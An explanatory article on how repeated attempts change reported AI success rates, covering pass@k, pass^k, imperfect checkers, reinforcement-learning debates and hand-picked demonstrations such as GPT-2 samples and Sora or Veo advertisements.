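# When an AI model succeeds once in fifty tries: per-attempt success rates, reported scores and what users can rely on

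## What a success rate says once a task can be tried many times

A large language model can solve a programming problem in one run and fail the same problem in the next, even though the model hasn't changed. Its ability on that problem is therefore a rate, and different ways of reporting the rate produce very different numbers. For a model that solves a problem in one run out of fifty on average, the score is 2% if single runs are counted, about 64% if the model gets credit when any of fifty runs succeeds, and practically zero if it gets credit only when all fifty succeed. All three scores are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for another will badly misjudge what the model can do for a user.

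Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An attempt is one complete, fresh run of a model on one task, ending in success or failure. The checker determines which, and can be a suite of software tests, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a comparison of database records, or a person reading the answer. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps (searching files, running code, changing a booking) instead of giving one answer. Terms vary between sources. For example, Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), calls an attempt a "trial" and a checker a "grader".

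### Why the same model gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software called the decoder picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a customer-support agent's first step on a refund request. The agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, passes the case to a human with 20.2%, asks a clarifying question with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. So about one run in fifty starts by denying the request, although the model and the request are the same in every run. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the decoder spreads its choices. In this example, halving the temperature cuts the chance of a denial to 0.1%, and doubling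 it raises the chance to 7.9%.

The chosen token then becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so an early difference can grow. In a chat, this may only change the wording, but an agent's text is often a command. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that retrieves records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens, but they return different records, and every later step builds on those records.

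A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the decoder always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which one model received the same one-line question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and a different order produces slightly different rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no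 longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

An agent's results also vary for reasons outside the model. Web pages change, and databases time out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a coding task on which some models begin by installing a large set of standard software libraries. This works if the machine has plenty of memory, but if memory is tight, the machine shuts the run down during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. When a task involves a conversation, the other party varies too. In the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays the customer from a fixed brief, and its messages differ on every run. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), changing only the simulated customer changed the same agent's average score.

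### The per-attempt success rate and three scores built on it

The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. It depends on the model, tools, task and checker together, so a different agent will have a different p on the same task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that when all of these stay fixed, trying again can change the outcome but not p. A success on the fortieth attempt therefore does not mean that the model has improved since the first.

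Three scores follow from p. The plainest is pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt over a set of tasks. (In practice most researchers run an agent once per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), so a published pass@1 is often a noisy estimate.)

The score pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. To find it, start from failure. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not influence another, all k fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case there is at least one success, so

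pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Evaluators usually estimate this from a larger pool of runs, not from a single batch of k. The score pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench*, and for independent attempts it is simply

pass^k = p^k.

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and the difference between them is the reliability gap. Anthropic uses the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Over three attempts, this agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, a reliability gap of 56 percentage points.

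These formulas assume that attempts are independent. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that pass^k predicts the result of k fresh attempts only if those attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed. An agent that carries notes over from a failed run breaks this condition, and so does a server fault that spoils a whole evening's runs. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for attempts that tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts, k attempts count for roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, fifty attempts count for between eight and nine. The paper calls the adjustment crude, but it correctly lowers the count for correlated attempts. Anyone who computes pass@50 from the formula above should first check whether the fifty attempts were independent.

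### One success in fifty, worked through

If a task has p = 0.02 and attempts are independent, fifty attempts all fail with probability 0.98^50 = 0.364, so the chance of at least one success is 63.6%. People often expect it to be closer to certainty because fifty attempts produce one success on average. But that average includes batches with no success (36.4% of them), exactly one (37.2%) and two or more (26.4%). The extra successes in some batches don't help a user whose batch has none.

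| Attempts (k) | At least one success (pass@k) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 50 | 63.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% |
| 149 | 95.1% |
| 228 | 99.0% |

The figure of roughly 63% for fifty attempts also holds for rarer successes if the number of attempts rises to match. A task that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63.2% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, and for rarer successes the chance approaches 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) defines a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 1 − 1/e chance of success. For p = 0.02, the hardness is 49.5 attempts.

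The mean wait for the first success is 1/p, or 50 attempts. The median is 35, by which point slightly more than half of users have had a success. The mean is higher because some users wait much longer, and about one in twenty still has no success after 148 attempts. As long as p really is 0.02, past failures don't shorten the expected wait, so a user who has just failed fifty times still faces an average wait of fifty more attempts.

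A model that succeeds once in fifty tries will rarely succeed twice in a row. The probability that two attempts both succeed is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. Someone who sees the model succeed and runs it again to show a colleague has a 98% chance of seeing it fail.

### Two models with the same average

We have considered only one task so far, but a benchmark has many, and p varies between them, sometimes enormously. We call this variation the difficulty spread. A single average doesn't show it, and two imaginary models illustrate how much that matters.

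Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A has a 2% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while model B always solves 2 of the tasks and never solves the other 98. Both have a pass@1 of 2%, so a table that lists only pass@1 would show them as equals. With fifty attempts per task, model A reaches a pass@50 of 63.6%, but model B stays at 2% because it solves the same two tasks every time. Retrying therefore helps model A's user and wastes money for model B's. However, model B's chance of solving a task on both of two attempts (pass^2) is still 2%, against 0.04% for model A, and a user who finds out which two tasks model B can solve can rely on it for those.

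Models A and B are the two extremes. However difficulty is spread across tasks, a model with a pass@1 of 2% has a pass@50 somewhere between model B's 2% and model A's 63.6%, and the average alone can't narrow that range. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is therefore a mistake, because it gives model A's result, which is the best case. The correct procedure, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes out, computes the chance of at least one success for each task from that task's own p and then averages those chances.

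Putting an average success rate into the formulas can cause a noticeable error even at k = 2. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of its work and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest, for an average of 35%. Using that average gives a pass@2 of 57.8% and a pass^2 of 12.3%. Applying the formulas to each task separately and weighting the results by each task's share of the work gives 51% and 19%. Using the average therefore overstates the benefit of retrying and understates the agent's consistency.

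Real models fall between A and B, and their results at large k depend mostly on the tasks with a very small p. On any single problem, the chance of having no success yet should shrink by a constant factor with each further attempt, but averages over whole benchmarks had been falling much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns in the results of a family of small language models on 128 mathematics problems. The models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so the average chance of having no success then comes almost entirely from problems on which they hardly ever succeed.

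Suppose a model's per-task success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its pass@1 is 50%. After k attempts at each task, 1/(k + 1) of the tasks remain unsolved, which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after ninety-nine. A model with a 50% success rate on every task has the same pass@1, but only 0.2% of its tasks remain unsolved after nine attempts. A buyer who knows only pass@1 could not tell the two models apart.

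### Which number matters depends on what happens after a failure

Some users get only one try because the agent's action, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. Users who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, and act on the first they get, are in the same position even if they could run the model again. For both groups, the relevant number is p for their own task, or pass@1 if they know only that their task resembles those in the benchmark. At p = 0.02, they fail 49 times in 50, and the chance of success on later runs does not help them.

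A model with a low success rate is much more useful to someone who can try many times and has a good checker, and pass@k describes that user's experience fairly. The clearest case is formal mathematics, where a program checks each step of a proof. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, treat such a program as an ideal checker, since any proof it accepts is correct. If it sometimes rejects a correct proof, the user only has to make more attempts. A model with p = 0.02 can then be well worth using if both the attempts and the checks take little time and money. At ten cents per attempt, a solution costs five dollars on average. If a person has to spend ten minutes checking each answer, the same solution takes more than eight hours of checking, and doing the task by hand may be quicker.

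Most checkers are imperfect. Software tests cover only some inputs, so they sometimes pass a wrong answer, which is called a false acceptance. When right answers are rare, even a low rate of false acceptance can make a large share of the accepted answers wrong. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. At p = 0.02, each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 0.98% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so about a third of accepted answers are wrong. With the same checker and a model at p = 0.5, about 1% are wrong.

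More attempts make it likelier that some answer passes the check, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right. Stroebl and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy has a ceiling, however many attempts are made. In the example the ceiling is 67%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula and shows that an imperfect checker's disadvantage grows gradually with the number of attempts. With five attempts, a user who takes the first answer that passes gets a right answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a perfect checker. With fifty attempts, the user gets a right answer 52% of the time, a wrong one 26% of the time and nothing in the remaining 22%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Once accepting a wrong answer does a little more than twice as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the user is better off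 making no attempts.

Because tasks vary in difficulty, a user seldom knows a task's per-attempt success rate, p, in advance, and a long run of failures is evidence that p is small. When p is small, a larger share of accepted answers is false. An answer that first passes on the fortieth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the second. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this result formally.

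A high pass@k is close to irrelevant to a user who can't check which answers are right. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from precision, how often the right answer can be picked out from the attempts. Pass@k measures only coverage. At p = 0.02, fifty attempts include a right answer 63.6% of the time, but a user who picks one of the fifty at random still has only a 2% chance of getting a right one. Taking the most common answer helps if the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely when it turns up once in fifty attempts. Brown and colleagues tried this kind of voting on mathematics problems, along with a second model trained to score answers, and the results of both methods levelled off while coverage kept rising.

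Some operators need every run to succeed. An agent in charge of a shop's refunds will handle the same kind of request many times, and each failure affects a customer who may never give it a second chance. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for this sort of work. They left pass@k to tasks like programming, where good tests exist and the aim is to find one solution. Most people would call a model reliable if it failed only once in fifty attempts, but its chance of completing fifty runs without a failure is 0.98^50, the same 36.4% as before. An operator who wants a 90% chance of fifty clean runs needs a per-attempt success rate of 99.8%.

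## Code generation and the origin of pass@k

Repeated attempts suit computer code because a machine can run a program and check whether it works. But until the late 2010s, researchers who generated code from English mostly scored it by how closely its text matched a reference program, even though two programs that look quite different can do the same job. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, ran the programs instead. They collected 18,356 C++ programs, averaging about 15 lines, from a programming contest site and paid 59 crowdworkers to describe them line by line in English. Their system had to turn the descriptions back into working programs.

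They called their measure "success rate at B", where B was a budget of trials. In each trial the system could compile one candidate program and run it on a set of public tests. It then had to submit a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The system succeeded about 25% of the time with its first-choice translation alone, and 44.7% with 100 trials. The trials were not independent, because the system worked down a ranked list of candidates and used the compiler's error messages to avoid repeating mistakes. But the 44.7% fairly describes what a user would get, provided the user has some tests and can wait for 100 compilations.

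Two years later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) presented Codex, a GPT model trained further on public Python code. The paper credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues and called it pass@k, but no longer required a single final program. A problem now counted as solved if any of k attempts passed its unit tests (small programs that check the output for given inputs). The same tests therefore both selected and scored the successful program.

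The paper also introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on a large part of GitHub, where people had already posted solutions to many existing exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 (72.3% in the paper's results table).

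The problems varied widely in difficulty. The paper prints three sample problems on which Codex's per-attempt success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In 100 attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve each of the first two at least once, but it would have only a 39% chance of solving the third. If its success rate had been 28.8% on every problem, it would have solved 97% of them within ten attempts, rather than the actual 46.8%.

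Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to work. One of the paper's charts shows each score at its own best temperature, but a user has to choose one setting and so would not get both scores.

### Choosing one program without the tests

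The 100-attempt score assumes that tests already exist. Chen and colleagues pointed out that this is not true of autocomplete, where a programmer wants one suggestion for a function that has no tests yet. They measured the difference on Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions.

| How Codex-S's program was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 37.7% |
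| From 100 attempts, the one with the highest average log-probability per token | 44.5% |
| From 100 attempts, any that passes the tests | 77.5% |

The extra 99 attempts raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points for someone with the tests and about 7 for someone without them. The researchers also used a second model, which writes descriptions of code, to choose the program from which the original description was easiest to recover. That worked better than choosing at random but worse than using the log-probabilities.

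Even a few tests help a great deal. In another experiment, Codex wrote 1,000 programs for each problem in APPS, a collection of coding-contest problems whose descriptions include three worked examples. The researchers discarded every program that failed the examples and scored the rest on the full tests. On the introductory problems, a single unfiltered program passed 4.1% of the time, a single program that had passed the examples succeeded 22.8% of the time, and at least one of the 1,000 programs passed for 25.0% of problems. On the hardest problems, the same three figures were 0.02%, 3.04% and 3.23%. A user who can write three examples of correct behaviour and run the model 1,000 times therefore gets a success rate close to pass@1000.

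### Estimating pass@k from a pool of attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds. This is correct on average but noisy, since each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead made more attempts, n (200 in their paper), and counted the successes, c. They then calculated the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n without replacement, would include at least one success.

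There are C(n, k) possible batches, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) consist entirely of failures. The estimate is therefore

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If a model succeeds once in fifty attempts, a random batch of ten of those attempts misses the success with probability C(49, 10) / C(50, 10) = 40/50, so the estimate of pass@10 is 20%.

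The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true value. If the n attempts are independent, any k of them drawn at random are also independent, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the example this gives 18.3%, which looks fine, since it is the true pass@10 for p = 0.02. But a pool of fifty attempts at p = 0.02 often contains no success, or two or three, and over many such pools the shortcut averages only 16.9%. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so pools with extra successes add less to the average than pools with none take away. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remains even when n is more than five times k. As it shrinks with larger n, a developer who runs more attempts can get a better score for the same model. (The earlier mistake of averaging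 success rates across tasks first leads to an overestimate instead.)

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With one success in fifty attempts, the estimated pass@50 is 100%, because the only possible batch of fifty includes the success. At p = 0.02, 63.6% of pools of fifty attempts would give an estimate of 100% for that task and the rest would give zero. These estimates average out to the true pass@50 of 63.6%, but none of them is close to it. This is a good reason to make n much larger than k.

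A cruder mistake is to count tests instead of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that a single program passes. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%. One that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, because any batch of five tests must include one that passed. Each program should instead count as one failed attempt. In the estimator, n and c should count whole attempts, because tests of the same program are not separate tries at the problem, and passing only some of them doesn't solve it.

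In a simulation with three invented agents, this mistake produced scores of 96% to 98% when the correct scores were between 0% and 12.5%. Jiang and colleagues call the mistake current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own evaluation framework, so they don't show how common it is elsewhere. They also ran a real coding agent once on each of five tasks. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average and fully solved one task. Their name for the corrected score, "reliability@k", is unfortunate, as is their description of it as the chance that a single deliberate attempt succeeds. For k = 5, the formula still gives the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

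### How the score grows with thousands of attempts

Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, far more than the Codex paper. Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects. An agent built on the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark and solved 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. However, SWE-bench checks solutions with tests that came with the human fix, so a developer whose bug is still open wouldn't have them.

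Smaller models showed even larger relative gains. Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, went from solving 0.02% of a set of contest problems in one attempt to 7.1% in 10,000 attempts, an increase of more than 300 times. If all the problems had been equally hard, a model with the same single-attempt rate would have solved 86% of them in 10,000 attempts. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts.

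In many of these experiments, coverage followed a regular curve. Schaeffer and colleagues write it as

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. They proved that, under mild conditions, this curve appears for large k exactly when the number of problems with a per-attempt success rate near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) for very small p. A low b means that many problems are almost hopeless, and it makes progress expensive. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many for b = 1, four times for b = 0.5 and sixteen times for b = 0.25.

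An evaluator can also forecast pass@k for a much larger k by using a modest number of attempts to estimate how per-attempt success rates vary across problems. In simulations where the true b was known, this method reduced the error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the pass@k curve. But the forecast depends on an assumed shape for the rarest successes, because an evaluator who sees fifty failures in fifty attempts can't tell whether the problem has p = 0.005 or the model will never solve it.

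A user who had to rely on voting or a scoring model to choose an answer gained almost nothing from the extra attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4% by increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000, but the share of problems solved using those selection methods rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Wrong answers that pass

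The gains in code also depend on the tests being right. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. With enough attempts, a program may pass such tests by luck. The overall results were similar without these problems, though. For 35 of the 122 contest problems they checked, the tests rejected some solutions known to be correct.

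False acceptances do more damage, and Stroebl and colleagues measured them. Each model made at least 200 attempts per problem. They accepted programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to decide which of those really worked. One task asked for only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

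The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, that share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The effect came largely from problems with poor tests, which suggests better tests would help a lot.

The arithmetic is harsh for a model that succeeds once in fifty tries. In the earlier example, a checker that passed 1% of wrong answers left about a third of the accepted answers wrong. If it passes 5% of them, the share of accepted answers that are right falls to

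0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29%.

The share of accepted answers that are right stays at 29% however many attempts the user makes. For that share to reach 90%, the checker could accept only about one in 440 wrong answers. A formal proof checker can meet that standard, but a handful of unit tests often can't.

False acceptance also inflates the benchmark score. With this checker, there is a 97% chance that at least one of fifty attempts passes, so a benchmark that used the same tests for scoring would report a pass@50 of 97%, when the true figure is 64%. A user who takes the first answer that passes gets a right one 28% of the time, a wrong one 69% of the time and no answer the rest of the time. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the problem entirely if they had used HumanEval's tests both to select programs and to score them.

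They also calculated how many attempts a user should allow. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free, because programs that pass only after many failed attempts are more often wrong. The harm from a wrong program varies widely, for example between a throwaway script and a payment system, and the study doesn't estimate it for any real application.

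### Whether training makes rare successes dependable

The best defence of pass@k is that it helps developers, more than users, by showing what a model could be trained to do reliably. If a model can solve a problem once in fifty tries, the developer can collect the successes and train the model on them. Later users may then get a solution in one attempt that used to take many.

A common training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the original models (base models) overtook them with tens or hundreds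 of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but had not extended its abilities. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend them and raised the whole pass@k curve.

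A mathematics answer can be right for the wrong reasons, so the researchers checked whether lucky guesses explained the base models' success at large k. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard questions it had answered correctly. Results were similar on code, which is much harder to get right by guessing.

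These results support half of the defence, because training did make single attempts more successful, which is what most users need. But pass@k was a poor predictor of how much they would improve. Across six training algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. The base model could also be the better choice for someone who has a good checker and can run hundreds of attempts.

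*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. Training usually makes only a few attempts per problem, eight in the controlled experiments of Yue and colleagues. At p = 0.02, all eight fail 85% of the time, so there is usually no success to reward. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the model and can make the rare solution even rarer. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified theoretical model in which problems share solution strategies. When different strategies suit different problems, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. Real training may not fit this theoretical model closely.

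Other replies concern the measurements. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that separate error bars on two curves can't establish that the curves cross, because the points on each curve reuse the same attempts. It recommends comparing the two models problem by problem. It also notes that base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight length limit cuts off more of their answers and can create or hide a crossing.

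*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates these effects and attributes the gains mainly to finishing within the limit and answering more reliably. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts at the problem and got all of them wrong. Such gains were rare, even though this test can overcount them. A base model with p = 0.02 would fail all eight attempts 85% of the time, and the trained model would then get credit for a problem the base model could already sometimes solve.

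The case that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve rests mostly on longer or different training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarizes a 2025 project, ProRL, which argued that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says that the narrowing depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team deciding whether to pay for a longer run. With 64 attempts per problem, its base model solved 20 of 30 problems and its trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled the run. It had not tested the ProRL method, and thirty problems are too few to settle the general question.

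*Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile the findings. It argues that what training can do depends on whether the base model already produces some complete solutions and whether it has the component skills. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning improved only models that already succeeded occasionally. Once the researchers had taught a model to combine its existing skills well enough to succeed occasionally, reinforcement learning produced large gains. Occasional successes therefore matter to developers, because without them this kind of training has nothing to reward.

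But training on occasional successes helps some models more than others. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) trained each of three models on problems it had failed on its standard single attempt but solved within eight further tries. On two sets of multiple-choice logic questions, single-answer accuracy rose by 12 and 15 percentage points for a Llama model and by about 5 for a Mistral model. A Qwen model barely changed, since extra attempts recovered only about 2% of its test problems.

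The gains came from problems that the first few extra attempts had solved. Problems that needed more attempts added no net gain within the same training budget. This may be partly because some late successes on multiple-choice questions are probably lucky guesses. A weak checker would make the problem worse. In the earlier example, where the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, 71% of the accepted answers used for training would be wrong.

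## Demonstrations chosen from many tries, and what viewers conclude

A demonstration often comes without the number of attempts that usually accompanies a benchmark score. The viewer sees a story, a film clip or a robot at work and can't tell whether the maker ran the model once or a thousand times. In a few cases the makers gave the number, either at the time or later, so we can compare what viewers saw with what the model usually produced.

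### How many tries some well-known demonstrations took

In February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included several samples of GPT-2's writing. For one, a person wrote the opening of a news report about English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the report in the same style, named the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and described the animals as four-horned. OpenAI labelled the continuation "machine-written, 10 tries".

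OpenAI also wrote in the post that it took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the samples were reasonable, but on technical or esoteric subjects the model could do badly. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that its staff had picked the samples by hand, which it called "meta-cherry-picking", but said it believed they were fairly representative. Three months later the company released about 250,000 outputs for each version and setting of the model, so anyone could see what GPT-2 usually wrote.

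In 2024, the Toronto production company Shy Kids used early access to Sora, OpenAI's video model, to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. OpenAI presented it alongside other artists' work, with a note that the artists had edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora generated. The note didn't include how much footage the artists had thrown away.

That came out in an interview with Patrick Cederberg, who handled the film's post-production, in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). He guessed that the team had generated 300 times as much footage as it used. He also spoke of "hundreds" of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds each, which doesn't quite fit. The film uses about ninety seconds of footage, so a ratio of 300 to 1 means seven and a half hours, or at least 1,350 clips. Six hundred clips of 15 seconds would give a ratio of 100 to 1. (Cederberg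 did warn that his maths was bad.)

Neither ratio is a success rate. The team edited the film like a documentary, and documentary makers also discard most of what they shoot. A 20-second clip may have been a success even if only three seconds of it were good. Cederberg estimated that Sora followed a request for a camera pan about six times in ten. That is closer to a per-attempt success rate, but it covers only one kind of instruction.

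The team also retouched Sora's output. Sora sometimes gave the balloon the wrong colour or drew a face on it, and the team corrected this by hand. They sped up clips that had come out in slow motion and used other software to raise the resolution. The team could not get Sora to produce a pan from the character's jeans up to his balloon head, so they generated a tall picture and created the movement by cropping it. Futurism, which had written about the film when it was new, later complained that making it had taken more human work than OpenAI initially suggested.

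PJ Ace used Google's video model Veo 3 to make an advertisement for the betting platform Kalshi, which was shown during the 2025 NBA Finals. In PetaPixel's *The ‘Most Unhinged’ AI-Generated Gambling Ad Ran During the NBA Finals* (2025), he says that he needed 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips, or one in every 20 to 27. The work took one person two days, and he estimates the saving at 95% compared with traditional advertising. A success rate of about 4% or 5% was good enough for him because he could reject bad clips by looking at them. A viewer who then asked Veo 3 for a single clip of similar difficulty would probably have been disappointed.

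Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas advertisement took far more material. According to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025), five people sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days, or over 460 clips per person per day. The 70,000 figure comes from a making-of video that the company released separately. Without a count of the clips that were good enough to use, we can't calculate a success rate from it. The Grocer (2025) reports that the advertisement earned the maximum rating of 5.9 stars in audience testing. The audience rated the finished advertisement, so the rating doesn't measure how often the model produces something worth showing.

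### What one success is worth as evidence

Suppose a viewer thinks a model is equally likely to be strong, with a per-attempt success rate of 0.9 on the task shown, or weak, with a rate of 0.02. The viewer then sees one success. How much this should change the viewer's mind depends on how likely each kind of model was to produce what the viewer saw.

If the maker ran the model once and would have shown the result either way, a strong model had a 90% chance of succeeding and a weak one had a 2% chance. The success therefore favours "strong" by 0.9 / 0.02, or 45 to 1, and the viewer should now be about 98% sure that the model is strong.

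If the maker ran the model 100 times and showed the best result, a strong model is practically certain to have succeeded at least once, but a weak one, as we saw earlier, would also have done so 86.7% of the time. The clip therefore favours "strong" by only 1 / 0.867, or 1.15 to 1. The viewer should be 54% sure that the model is strong, barely more than before seeing the clip. A viewer who mistakes the clip for a first try will be 98% sure.

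| Attempts behind the one success shown | Odds in favour of "strong" | Chance that the model is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 to 1 | 97.8% |
| 10 | 5.5 to 1 | 84.5% |
| 50 | 1.6 to 1 | 61.1% |
| 100 | 1.15 to 1 | 53.6% |

The viewer usually doesn't know which row applies, but even a mild suspicion of selection should make a large difference. Suppose the viewer thinks there is a 90% chance the clip was a single try and a 10% chance the maker picked it from 100. The chance of seeing a success is then 91% for a strong model and 10.5% for a weak one, so the odds fall from 45:1 to less than 9:1. This assumes that makers of strong and weak models are equally likely to retry. In practice, the maker of a weak model has more need to retry, which would lower the odds further.

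A reel of many clips is better evidence than one clip, but each clip adds less if the maker selected it from many attempts. If the maker picked five clips, on five separate tasks, each from 100 attempts, and the model has the same success rate on all five tasks, then each clip favours "strong" by a factor of 1.15. Together they favour it by 1.15⁵, or about 2 to 1. A single successful first try, honestly reported, is much stronger evidence than all five clips.

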